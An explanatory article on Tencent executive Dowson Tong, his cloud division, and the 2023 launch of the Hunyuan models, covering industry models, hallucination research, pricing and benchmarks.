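# Dowson Tong, Tencent Cloud and the launch of the Hunyuan models

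## Dowson Tong's role at Tencent and who builds Hunyuan

Dowson Tong (汤道生, Tang Daosheng in Mandarin) is Senior Executive Vice President of Tencent, the Chinese social media and games company that runs the messaging app WeChat. He is also chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), which sells cloud computing and software to other organisations. Since September 2023 CSIG has also sold access to Hunyuan, Tencent's family of foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The recent language models in the family use the short name Hy. Tencent (2026) announced the current one, Hy4, on 4 November 2026.

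Tong often speaks about Hunyuan in public, but he does not run the team that trains it. He is responsible for selling the model and keeping its customers, and he speaks from that position when he describes what it can do for industry and how far companies can rely on it.

### Career

Tong has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan and a master's in electrical engineering from Stanford, according to his page on Tencent's website, *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)*. Before Tencent, he worked for two American software companies. He managed the development and testing of servers and applications at Oracle, and led the development of very large email and messaging systems at Sendmail, according to a conference biography, One Giant Leap's *Dowson Tong*. He joined Tencent in 2005, according to another speaker's biography, Singapore FinTech Festival's *Dowson Tong*.

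He spent his first thirteen years there mostly on consumer products. He led QQ, Tencent's original messaging service, as well as the social network Qzone and the streaming service QQ Music, and rose to president of the Social Network Group, the division responsible for QQ. Tencent does not date the individual posts on his page, but their order is clear enough from his public conversation in June 2026 with Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. In the transcript, 半月谈's *万字长文讲清AI最新趋势及如何真正落地* (2026), Yao recalls Tong's stories of Qzone, then QQ Music, then the cloud business and finally Yuanbao, Tencent's consumer chatbot.

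Yao asked what had stayed the same across all of these. Tong answered that the job was still to find out what users need and meet those needs, whether the user is a teenager or a company. He thought that the maker of a product can now plan less of it in advance. Older software offered a menu of functions, which Tong compared to ready-made dishes. An AI product has to cope with whatever the user types, which its makers cannot know beforehand.

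Tong moved to the business side in October 2018, when Tencent put him in charge of the new CSIG. Sijia Jiang of Reuters called him the group's president that autumn in *Tencent to shift focus to industry for future growth*; he is now its chief executive. He also shares responsibility for Tencent's advertising business and its Technology Committee.

### What CSIG sells, and why Tencent created it

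Tencent created CSIG in a reorganisation announced on 30 September 2018, which CGTN's *Tencent announces restructuring, new business groups* (2018) describes as the company's first in six years. Tencent had grown rich on consumers, but a senior executive told Caixin (2018) that it now wanted a major shift towards business customers. The reorganisation also merged three consumer divisions, including Tong's Social Network Group, into one. Tencent (2018) wrote of connecting the "Consumer Internet" with the "Industrial Internet", its name for online services that companies and public bodies use in their work.

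Asia Times reported that the new group included Tencent Cloud and Tencent's work on retail, education, healthcare, security and location services. The group also aimed to serve manufacturers, transport operators and energy companies.

Tencent was catching up in much of this market. Its cloud business was established in games and video, industries it already worked in, but weaker in fields such as public administration and tourism. In May 2019 Tong and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, joined the heads of the other business groups at a company event in Yunnan to explain the plan. Caixin (2019) reported that Tencent would use its enormous consumer base to attract cloud customers. For instance, a city government that bought a tourism service from Tencent could hope to reach visitors through an app they already had on their phones.

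The group's basic product is rented computing. Customers run their software on Tencent's machines and pay for what they use. According to 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：腾讯云正加快全球数据中心建设* (2026), Tong said in October 2026 that the network had over two million servers in 25 regions and 70 availability zones (separate sites within a region, so that a failure at one does not stop the others). Tencent gave almost the same count of regions and zones in 2023, but it has opened or enlarged data centres in Frankfurt, Osaka, Riyadh, Mexico, Malaysia and Thailand over the past year. Tong also claimed three-digit percentage growth in overseas demand for AI, according to 韦's *腾讯汤道生：过去一年，腾讯云海外AI需求实现三位数增长* (2026). It is hard to judge the size of the business from that rate without knowing the starting figure.

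Besides computing, CSIG sells databases, AI tools and packages for particular sectors. At its October 2026 conference, Tencent reported having more than 100 car makers as customers and its dashboard software in over 20 million vehicles, according to 紫牛新闻's *这场全球数字生态大会，秀出了哪些AI”肌肉”？* (2026). Hospitals, pharmacies and drug companies are also customers. One of these hospitals, a women's and children's centre in Guangzhou, uses an AI assistant to answer patients' basic questions around the clock and passes harder requests to a second system.

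### How a company uses a model

A retailer that wants a similar assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns will almost certainly start from someone else's foundation model, because training one from scratch takes vast amounts of text and computing power. The usual measures of scale are the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the values that are adjusted during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. At the 2023 launch, Tencent said Hunyuan had over 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens. Hy3, which Tencent released in July 2026, has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them at any one step, which lowers the cost of each answer.

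The retailer's simplest option is an API, which lets its software send each customer's question to a model on Tencent's servers and get an answer back. The retailer pays by the token. It needs no special hardware and can start quickly, but the model won't have any information about the retailer's products or returns policy unless the software includes it with the question.

Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's parameters. The retailer, or Tencent on its behalf, continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as several thousand past exchanges in which staff gave good answers. The assistant can pick up the company's vocabulary and manner, but someone has to prepare the examples and repeat the process when the business changes.

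The retailer could also run its own copy of a model on machines it owns or rents. Customer records then stay within systems it controls, but it has to pay for the hardware and the staff to look after it. Tencent has made this easier by publishing some of its models, including Hy3, for anyone to download. A company that runs a free copy in its own data centre may never become a Tencent Cloud customer.

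Cloud companies sell models, tools for adapting them and computing power as a package called Model-as-a-Service (MaaS). Tencent introduced its version in June 2023, three months before it put Hunyuan on sale.

Whichever option the retailer picks, the assistant will sometimes hallucinate, meaning it will state something false as fact. It might promise a 60-day refund when the shop allows 30. Supplying the correct policy with every question makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Mistakes can do more harm when the assistant becomes an agent, a system in which a model plans and carries out tasks using software tools. An agent could look up the order, wrongly decide that the customer qualifies and issue the refund itself, so the shop would lose money as well as having to apologize.

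Tong's own example is customer service. In an August 2026 essay for Tencent's in-house magazine, summarised in 紫牛新闻's *腾讯汤道生谈AI长跑* (2026), he distinguished personal agents, which work for the individual user, from service agents, which follow the intentions of the company that provides them. He wrote that service agents are responsible for all the data they give out and have to guard against misuse by the people who talk to them.

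### Who builds Hunyuan

Tong and Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president, presented Hunyuan in September 2023. Tong explained what it offered to companies, while Jiang described the engineering. Tencent's launch announcement gave Jiang's corporate title but not his business group. Later events suggest it was the Technology Engineering Group (TEG), which builds technology for the whole company and which Tencent described in 2018 as a separate business group from CSIG. Yuanbao belonged to TEG before it moved to Tong's division. Jiang oversaw Tencent's AI Lab until March 2026, when the company folded it into the Hunyuan team. By then, the heads of the model departments were reporting to TEG's president, Lu Shan.

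*姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统* (李, 2026) reports that Tencent ran two model teams in parallel from April 2025, one for language models and one for multimodal models, which handle images, video and sound, and that Yao Shunyu quietly joined from OpenAI that September. Yao had made his name in agent research. He proposed ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, and at OpenAI he worked on the agent products Operator and Deep Research.

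Tencent announced his position on 17 December 2025. He reports to Martin Lau as chief AI scientist in the CEO's office, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). He also reports to Lu Shan at TEG as head of the departments for language models and AI infrastructure. Tong is not in either reporting line.

Tencent put Yao in charge of both the language model and its infrastructure, even though Tong runs the cloud business. According to an internal notice quoted by The Key Executives, the new department is responsible for the platforms for training large models and for inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) reports two other new units, for AI data and for data computing, but according to The Key Executives the AI data unit was an existing department under a new name.

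Two further reorganisations in 2026 enlarged Yao's area. In March Tencent dissolved the AI Lab, founded in 2016, and moved some of its staff to Yao's team. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that Jiang would no longer oversee the lab and that the head of multimodal models would report to Lu Shan. *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (黄, 2026) reported that on 23 July Tencent merged the language and multimodal departments into a single foundation model department under Yao, which put him in charge of text, images, video, speech and 3D generation.

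Tencent said the merger was meant to improve efficiency, but outside observers also saw it as a way to fix a weakness in multimodal AI. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) called this an area in which Tencent had yet to distinguish itself. Tencent published a model for generating 3D worlds in April 2026, so Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* was too harsh when it reported in August that the company had released no new multimodal model since November 2025. But Tencent had released no new video model in that period, while ByteDance and Alibaba moved ahead. By September, Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, had taken over the multimodal work and was reporting directly to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

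Tong describes the arrangement the same way. When he introduced Yao to cloud customers in June 2026, he said Yao led the building of Hunyuan. After Hy4 came out, Yao and the Hunyuan team spent two hours on Reddit on 21 November answering questions about its size and shortcomings, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

### What Tong controls

Tong controls how most companies get access to Hunyuan. His division runs Tencent Cloud, including TokenHub, which sells API access to Hy3, and a platform where customers build their own agents. The division also works with customers before and after the sale. Tong does not control Hunyuan's design or training, or the people who do that work. WeChat and the games business are also outside his division.

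Since 2025 Tong has also overseen a growing set of applications, many of them for consumers. Yuanbao moved first, from TEG to CSIG. QQ Browser, the typing tool Sogou Input Method and the research assistant ima followed from the Platform and Content Group. TMTPost's *Tencent Reshapes AI Strategy, Integrates Key Products into CSIG* reported the second move on 20 February 2025 and described the Yuanbao transfer as already complete. A Tencent representative confirmed the reshuffle to Iris Deng of the South China Morning Post, who reported it in *Chinese tech giant Tencent restructures AI product portfolio as competition heats up*.

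It is less clear when Tong took over Tencent Docs, the company's online document editor. Tencent's management page lists it among the products he has taken on since 2025, but neither report of the February 2025 transfers mentions it. Tong wrote in his August 2026 essay that the Docs team came back to CSIG just when WorkBuddy, the group's agent for office work, needed more investment. Because WorkBuddy dates from early 2026 and Tong's account is more specific than the management page, 2026 is the likelier year. His account also implies that CSIG had owned Docs before.

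These applications give Tong some influence over a model he does not manage. His product teams work with Yao's researchers on what the model should do well and give them evidence of where it fails. Tong wrote in the essay that many Tencent products connect to several models and choose among them by ability and price, so even Tencent's own products can use other models instead of Hunyuan for some tasks.

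In the same essay, Tong recalled that CSIG, his own division, had closed a number of loss-making software products during years of cost-cutting. He also wrote that problems with computing power had held back Tencent's models, and that Hy3 had a simpler architecture and put more weight on the quality of its training data, but these points were a second-hand account of other people's work.

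## Tong's case for industry-specific models in mid-2023

Tong was selling AI models to companies before Tencent had a general one to offer. On 19 June 2023, Tencent Cloud launched its Model-as-a-Service at an event in Beijing. Baidu and Alibaba had already presented general models, and *Tencent throws hat into large model ring* (Cheng, 2023) cited a count of at least 79 Chinese models with over a billion parameters each. Tencent instead offered industry models, which are adapted with the data and knowledge of one sector, such as finance or tourism. Tong argued that most companies would do better with one of these than with a general model like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

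### The June 2023 launch

Tencent described the new product as a "curated store", according to TechNode. Customers chose a model and adapted it on TI, Tencent Cloud's platform for developing and running AI. Lv (2023), in *Tencent Launches AI Models Targeting Individual Industries*, reported more than 50 solutions for 10 industries, including finance, tourism, media and education. These solutions were applications of the models, so the count does not show how many separate models Tencent had. By September Tencent was advertising 20 industries but still "more than 50" solutions.

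The first named customers were the state broadcaster China Media Group, Shanghai University and Fujian Big Data Group, according to Ben Jiang in *Tencent jumps on ChatGPT bandwagon by rolling out LLM for corporate clients*. Lv concluded from the demonstrations that the service mainly helped existing clients upgrade old applications and had attracted only a handful of new clients. Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, said the industry models were at an early stage and that Tencent needed partners who understood each industry. Wu also acknowledged that clients found language models expensive but thought the price was justified, as Cui reported in *Tencent rolls out LLM for corporate business*.

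Tong (2023), in *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses*, explained how a customer would use the store. This is Tencent's edited text of a speech he gave that July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His main example was a customer service assistant for a leading online travel company, which he did not name. A company like this would go through roughly five steps:

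1. It picks the closest industry model, in this case Tencent's "Cultural Tourism Large Model".
2. It prepares its own data, such as past conversations with customers and descriptions of its hotels, and fine-tunes the model on them.
3. It tests the result, corrects the data where the answers are poor, and trains again.
4. It deploys the model privately, with encryption and controls on who can use it.
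5. It keeps testing and retraining after the launch, because hotels close and refund rules change.

Tong said the finished assistant could plan a whole holiday, including transport and hotels, and give customers direct links to book it. He also said it increased sales, but gave no figures.

The booking links need current availability, which fine-tuning cannot provide. A model can learn from past conversations how a good agent recommends a beach hotel, but other software has to look up whether that hotel has a room free tonight and pass the answer to the model. Ctrip, China's biggest travel agency, announced its own tourism model in the same month as Tong's speech. It combined an undisclosed general model and a large collection of filtered travel data with real-time data and Ctrip's search algorithms, according to TechNode's *Chinese travel booking site Ctrip unveils AI model offering tourism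 tips* (2023). The real-time data probably mattered at least as much as the specialised training for anyone who wanted to book something.

Tong's other example was Qidian, Tencent's software for managing customer relationships. Tencent had fine-tuned a model for its customer service function, and Tong said the answers were now more accurate, detailed and human. Sales staff could also query their company's data in ordinary language, without learning to use analysis software. Querying data is weaker evidence for an industry model than the customer service assistant, because it depends mostly on understanding loosely worded questions and having access to the right data.

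Tencent also announced new uses at the conference, including simultaneous translation and financial risk control. It said its model made risk control ten times as efficient as traditional methods, according to TMTPost's *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race* (2023). This claim is hard to assess without knowing how Tencent measured efficiency.

### Tong's argument

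Tong first argued that general models learn mostly from public information, which he said contains errors, rumours and biases and lacks professional know-how, as Cheng reported. A company that uses such a model to serve its customers may pass the errors on to them, and Tong warned of huge legal liabilities and public relations crises. In the July speech, he listed regulatory compliance among the things businesses should attend to themselves, which leaves much of the responsibility with them.

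This part of the argument conflates two causes of mistakes. A model may repeat a rumour from its training data, which cleaner data would help prevent. But it may also get a shop's refund policy wrong because it has never seen the policy. An industry model trained on excellent retail data would make the same mistake, since the policy is specific to one shop. Tong's answer was for companies to go further and build "exclusive" models with their own data, so his case depends on how well this works.

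Tong also argued that larger models are more expensive to train, and he thought most companies wanted a suitable model at a reasonable price. Wu said that small models could meet many needs efficiently. Privacy was another reason, because companies have to expose sensitive records when they adapt a model. Tencent's package let them do this under their own control.

The argument suited Tencent, whose own general model was still in development, but competitors that already had general models were making it too. Huawei's Pangu 3.0 had three layers, with general models at the bottom, industry models in the middle and models for single tasks at the top. Huawei could train a customer's own model on the lower layers. Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, also said companies needed industry models, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023). Baidu wanted to make them to order,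 much as a chip foundry manufactures other firms' designs.

### The 70 to 80 percent claim

Wenhui Daily quoted the best-known part of Tong's case, his claim that general models can solve 70 to 80 percent of the problems in 100 scenarios but may not fully meet a company's needs in any particular one. A second article on the same page put the figure at 80 percent and added that the remaining 20 percent easily goes wrong and causes confusion. Tencent's edited text gives the figure as "up to 80 percent".

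None of these versions comes with a test, a sample of questions, a named model or a definition of a solved problem. Tong's number is best read as an executive's rough impression of the market in mid-2023.

It still matters whether the impression was about right. Suppose a travel company receives 10,000 customer queries a day, and staff spend six minutes on each one the model doesn't resolve. If the model resolves 80 percent, the top of Tong's range, 2,000 queries are left and the company needs 25 people on eight-hour shifts. If it resolves 70 percent, the bottom of the range, 3,000 are left and the company needs about 38 people, half as many again.

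The kind of failure matters more than the total. The company loses six minutes if the model passes a question it cannot answer to a person, but a customer who is confidently given the wrong visa rule may miss a flight. If only one in twenty of the 2,000 failures were wrong answers like this, 100 people a day would get bad advice. A company deciding whether to rely on a model would need to know this rate, which Tong's figure does not give separately.

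Tong's comparison is also incomplete, because he never said what percentage of problems an industry model would solve. Ctrip's specialised assistant, a partial check, was helping customers resolve over 70 percent of their flight and hotel problems without staff by the end of 2023, according to a briefing from China's Ministry of Culture and Tourism. That is roughly the share Tong credited to general models. The two figures may measure different things, and travel bookings may be harder than average, but the Ctrip result gives no sign that specialisation raised the share.

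### Does adding company data reduce hallucination?

Companies now add their own information to a model mainly by fine-tuning it, as Tong recommended, or by using retrieval. In retrieval, software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's parameters. Researchers described the technique in 2020, so it was available when Tong gave his speech. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the default for companies that need a model to answer questions about their own documents.

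Fine-tuning is a risky way to teach a model facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they could not. The researchers then tested the models on other questions the models had reliably answered before. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent while the models were learning the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned the new facts. When the researchers trained without the new facts, accuracy held steady.

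The damage came mainly from new names that resembled old ones. After a model learned that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the names with random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This is a risk for a travel company, because its hotels and resorts tend to have realistic names.

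Kaplan and colleagues also cut the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from the outputs of a copy saved early in training. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Fine-tuning only part of the network also did little harm, but it taught the model the format and almost none of the facts. A company could therefore reasonably fine-tune an assistant to adopt its tone while keeping its refund policy elsewhere.

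Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tested something closer to what Tong's customers would have done. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model from 2023, on question-and-answer pairs about a software library. The fine-tuned model still got about 18 percent of the test questions wrong, although they were very similar to its training questions. Llama 2 is far behind current models, but it fairly represents what a company could adapt at the time.

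Retrieval has produced better results in customer service. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, avoided fine-tuning because LinkedIn's support information changes too quickly for repeated retraining. They instead gave a small general model help articles and product documents to work from. In a test on 100 past support interactions, 4.8 to 6.2 percent of answers from simple versions of the system made claims that the retrieved articles did not support. The full system, which had stricter instructions to rely on the articles, brought this below 0.1 percent. An AI judge scored the answers, but it agreed with human reviewers only 87 percent of the time on a separate set of chats, so the last figure is too precise to take literally. The two-week live trial is more convincing. The share of customers who got answers without staff help rose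 by 9 percentage points compared with the old system.

Retrieval can also fail badly. *SoK* (2026) reports that legal research tools using it hallucinated up to 33 percent of the time, despite their vendors' claims. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of a company assistant that cited sources that did not match its claims. A wrong or outdated document will usually produce a wrong answer, and LinkedIn's measure would not catch the error because the document still supports the answer. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) reports that hallucinations fell from 21.4 to 6.8 percent when the system checked each passage and answer separately.

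These experiments used different models and definitions, so their error rates cannot be compared directly. The experiments do suggest that Tong was right that companies needed to add their own information, but that the method he recommended was a poor choice for facts that change often.

### General ability and private data

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, later gave a reason to doubt the narrow approach. In his June 2026 conversation with Tong, published by 半月谈, he said that the makers of older AI systems could concentrate on one kind of data. A translation product, for example, needed little besides good translation data. Language models are different because what they learn in one area carries over to others. Yao said that even a team that only wants a coding agent now needs a model that is good at chat, search, reasoning and following instructions. Tencent's work on Yuanbao,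 for instance, had improved search and chat abilities that WorkBuddy could also use.

Tong's travel assistant needs the same breadth. A customer might ask for somewhere warm in February that is easy with a toddler and a grandmother who uses a wheelchair. Answering that takes more than knowledge of hotels. An industry model built on a strong general model would keep some of that breadth, so Yao's point does not rule out Tong's design. It does count against a small model that gives up general skill for specialist knowledge.

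Two Chinese travel booking platforms, Tongcheng Travel and Fliggy, later connected their services directly to DeepSeek's general model, in early 2025, according to Le (2025) in *AI Still Lacks the Human Touch for Personalized Travel Planning*. People in the industry told Le that fully personalised itineraries were still premature. Tencent continued to favour industry models for some time. Si (2024), in *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice*, still called them key to using AI across the economy. By January 2026, Tong was emphasising letting customers choose among many models, as Tencent Cloud (2026) reported from Davos.

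The best defense of Tong's case is that a general model still has no access to a company's private data, and someone has to decide what it may see. Yao argued similarly in the same conversation that as models get better at handling complicated inputs, the competitive advantage increasingly goes to whoever has the original information about a person or a company.

Access rules are also a reason to keep sensitive facts outside the model. A travel agency's staff may need to see negotiated hotel discounts that its customers must not see. If the agency fine-tunes a shared model on those discounts, a customer who asks the right question might learn them. With retrieval, the software can check who is asking before it fetches the document. Tong's concern for privacy was therefore sound, but a company can address it with retrieval and a general model running on its own machines.

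## The launch of Hunyuan on Tencent Cloud in September 2023

Tencent launched Hunyuan, its own general model, on 7 September 2023 at the Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in Shenzhen, its annual event for business customers. Less than three months earlier, Tong had begun telling companies that an industry model would suit them better than a general one. Tencent's staff had been testing Hunyuan since at least early August, when they could use it to chat, generate images and write text for web pages, according to TechNode's *Tencent begins AI model beta tests* (2023). The launch put the model on sale to other companies in China, which could test it and build applications on it.

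### What Tencent presented

Tong and Jiang Jie both spoke at the summit, and news reports differ on which of them announced that Hunyuan had over 100 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens of text. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan large language model* (2023) credits Tong, while Cao's *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* (2023) credits Jiang. OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Quartz. Hunyuan may therefore have been smaller than GPT-3, but it was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

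Tong said Hunyuan was good at understanding Chinese, creating content, reasoning and carrying out tasks reliably. Jiang made the more specific claims about errors and rival models. Wu Yunsheng presented updates to the industry models, and Qiu Yuepeng, the president of Tencent Cloud, argued that the cloud was the best place to run large models, according to the technology site Leiphone's coverage of the summit (2023).

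Tencent also said it had connected Hunyuan to 50 of its own products, including its advertising, games and payment services, but these integrations were at different stages. Gao, in *China's tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan*, reported that the model had gone through internal testing in these products. Tencent Cloud Developer's *What Is Tencent's Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?* describes a mixture of testing and early production use. The assistant in Tencent Docs, for example, was still in beta. Tencent was therefore trying the model widely, but the figure doesn't show that 50 products already depended on it.

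### Three levels of the enterprise offer

Tencent's *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (2023) describes three levels at which Tencent sold its AI to companies. The levels differ mainly in how much work the customer has to do.

- **Hunyuan itself.** A company could send requests to the model through an API, or fine-tune it on Tencent's public cloud with its own data. This gave the customer the most freedom, but it had to write the surrounding software and test the answers.
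- **Ready-made industry models.** A company that wanted something closer to a finished product could choose from the range that had grown out of the June store.
- **Applications with AI built in.** Tencent had added AI features to ten of its own applications, including Tencent Meeting, Tencent Docs and WeCom, its messaging app for workplaces. The customer's staff could use these without building anything.

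Tencent Meeting is the clearest example of the third level. Users could ask its new assistant in ordinary language for information from a meeting, and it could summarize the meeting minutes after it ended. In Tencent Docs, Hunyuan could handle over a hundred Excel formulas and draw charts from tables, according to Cui in *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan*. Tong himself launched an assistant for Lexiang, Tencent's software for staff training and shared company knowledge.

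An unreliable model's mistakes are easier to catch in these uses. Someone who attended the meeting can spot an error in the summary, and a spreadsheet user can check whether a formula gives a sensible total. But a customer asking a shop's AI assistant about refunds usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

Tencent's Model-as-a-Service platform also offered more than 20 open-source models alongside Hunyuan, including Bloom and Meta's Llama 2. Anyone can download and adapt open-source models, subject to their licences.

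### Prices and early customers

Tencent did not give a price for Hunyuan in its launch announcement, but its prices just before a round of cuts in May 2024 give some idea of the cost. Futu News' *Tencent's big deal join the war* lists those prices as 0.008 yuan per 1,000 tokens for the small "lite" version and 0.1 yuan per 1,000 input tokens for "pro", the largest.

A travel company might send the model 10,000 queries a day, each with 1,000 tokens to cover the question and the relevant policies. At the old prices, the input alone would cost 1,000 yuan a day with pro and 80 yuan with lite. Tencent then made lite free and cut the pro input price to 0.03 yuan per 1,000 tokens, which would reduce the pro bill to 300 yuan. Deng reported in *Tencent latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war* that the price of pro's output stayed the same. A company that budgeted using the earlier prices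 would have greatly overestimated what it needed, but it could not have known this in 2023.

Tencent did not name any outside company using Hunyuan in the launch announcement either. It signed several partnerships at the summit, including with Merlin Entertainments for the Legoland resorts in China, the historic town of Tongli and the technology company Sensoro, but Leiphone does not describe any of these partners as a customer for the Hunyuan API. All the named uses of the model were inside Tencent, where product teams could ask the model's developers for help. That experience was useful, but an outside customer such as a hospital or bank would not have the same support.

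### The hallucination claim

Jiang claimed that Hunyuan hallucinated less than its competitors. He said most language models were still limited to simple leisure uses where mistakes did not matter much, and Tencent wanted companies to use Hunyuan for work.

Reports differ on the size of the improvement. Quartz quotes Jiang as saying that Tencent's method cut the hallucination rate by 30 to 50 percent compared with common open-source models. Ye (2023), in *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use*, gives 30 percent compared with Llama 2, and Cui gives at least 30 percent without naming a comparison. These figures are compatible, but Gao gives the comparison as ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, which would be a much stronger claim. This is probably a mistake, since Jiang and Tencent's developer account both refer to open-source models.

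Even the correct version omits Hunyuan's actual rate of false answers, which is the number a customer would most want. Jiang's figure, a reduction of 30 to 50 percent, would mean 10 to 14 false answers per 100 questions if an open-source model gave 20, or 20 to 28 if it gave 40.

Tencent Tech's *Why Do Large Language Models Hallucinate and How to Reduce It?* explains part of the method, which Tencent called a "truth-seeking" algorithm. While a language model is working on an answer, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, known as hidden states. Tencent's method works on these numbers in three steps:

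1. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts inputs into categories, examines the hidden states.
2. It looks for patterns that tend to occur when the model is about to hallucinate.
3. If it finds one, the algorithm adjusts the hidden states before the model continues, to push it towards a true answer.

Tencent Tech says Tencent introduced the algorithm in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it also says the adjustment happens when the model produces answers. Both could be true if the classifier learned its patterns during training and Tencent then used it on the finished model. The account is too short to confirm this, and Tencent Tech does not explain how Tencent decided which training examples counted as hallucinations.

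The method can help only if the model already contains the right answer in some form. For example, the training data may include claims that a popular remedy works and claims that it doesn't, and the method could make the model more likely to give the better-supported one. It can't supply a hotel's cancellation policy that wasn't in the training data, a weakness Tong's industry models shared.

The benchmark has a similar limit. Tencent measured the 30 to 50 percent reduction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The original questions are in English, whereas Tencent was marketing Hunyuan largely for its ability in Chinese. A good score is evidence that the model resists common myths, but it is weak evidence about whether the model will invent a clause when it summarises a contract.

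Tencent also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses, to train Hunyuan to recognise questions designed to mislead it. Tencent said such work raised Hunyuan's refusal rate for improper questions by 20 percent. It also changed how the model tracks word order, to improve its handling of long texts, and encouraged it to reason in steps. Tencent's in-house training software, Angel, was twice as fast as mainstream alternatives, which helps with cost rather than accuracy.

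Tencent Tech acknowledged that these methods could not eliminate hallucinations. Two years later, the University of Hong Kong's business school (2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and still called hallucination a key bottleneck for professional use. Its researchers separated false statements about the world from answers that departed from the material or instructions the model was given. Jiang gave a single percentage that did not separate the two, although the second type matters more to a company that supplies its own documents.

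### The comparisons with GPT

Jiang was more modest about Hunyuan's overall ability. According to Yicai Global, he said it beat GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, in many respects but still trailed GPT-4, and that Chinese companies should be frank about the gap. Hunyuan could write articles of up to 4,000 words, for example, compared with 1,000 for GPT-3.5, he said.

Some reports sound more favourable to Hunyuan. Cheng (2023), in *Tencent unveils large language model*, reported Jiang's claim that Hunyuan was better than GPT-4 at writing long Chinese texts and at certain maths problems, and Quartz reported that it scored higher than GPT-4 on China's university entrance exam. These reports don't contradict the less favourable ones, because a model can do better on a few tasks, especially in the language its makers care most about, and still be weaker overall.

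Hunyuan scored a record 86.918 on the Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation, a standard set of tests, ahead of Alibaba's AliceMind at 86.685. Because both had already passed the human score and were less than a quarter of a point apart, the results would not give a company much reason to choose one over the other.

Hunyuan also ranked first for model development and model capability in a 66-item test by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. This test is more relevant to buyers because it covers more than language puzzles. But the academy was also working with Tencent Cloud on standards for industry models, and the two published a report on them at the same summit. A company choosing a model would have learned more by running a few hundred of its own past queries through Hunyuan and its rivals.

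### Tong's interview with CNBC

In an interview before the summit, CNBC's Emily Tan asked Tong about China's new rules on generative AI. He said the technology was so new that nobody knew how it would affect society, and that it was "prudent" to have some guardrails. He thought the guardrails would help keep services good enough to avoid creating and spreading false information.

US export restrictions made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced graphics processors, which they needed to train large models. Tong acknowledged that this would slow development and said that demand for computing power in China far exceeded supply. Companies were responding by concentrating on specific uses and building models of a suitable size. He hoped supply would increase in the coming months, which was too optimistic, judging by his later account of how computing problems held back Tencent's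 models.

On the day Tencent launched Hunyuan, its proprietary model, Dowson Tong said many customers "would benefit more by leveraging open-source models" and training them on their own data for their own needs. He added that using a model for one designated purpose could also help protect data.

Tong's division sells computing and the tools to adapt models, so a customer that adapts Llama 2 on Tencent Cloud still pays Tencent. The division loses the revenue from Hunyuan but keeps the customer. If Tong had insisted on Hunyuan, a company that preferred an open model might have gone to Alibaba, which had opened its own model to outside developers that August.

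At the summit, Tong similarly said that different uses needed different models and that Tencent wanted to help each customer choose the most suitable tool, according to a newswire report by AASTOCKS (2023) citing the Shanghai news site The Paper. He also thought it was too early to discuss specific commercial prospects because the competition was still in its "first kilometre".

The companies with the most reason to buy Hunyuan were probably those that needed strong Chinese and broad abilities but lacked the staff to adapt and maintain a model themselves. Tong's advice implied that a company with good technical staff and one narrow task should choose something else.

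Tencent described Hunyuan as general-purpose in a statement to Global Times, reported in *Tencent launches large language model 'Hunyuan' amid global generative AI frenzy* (2023), but two weeks later wrote that it had developed the model specifically for business and industry. In that second article, Tong again argued against relying on a general-purpose model alone. By that argument, Hunyuan was a starting point that most customers would have to adapt. Tencent has since removed much of the conflict between proprietary and open models by releasing some open models of its own, including a preview version of Hy4.

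### The interim rules and why companies came first

The rules Tong called prudent were the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies.

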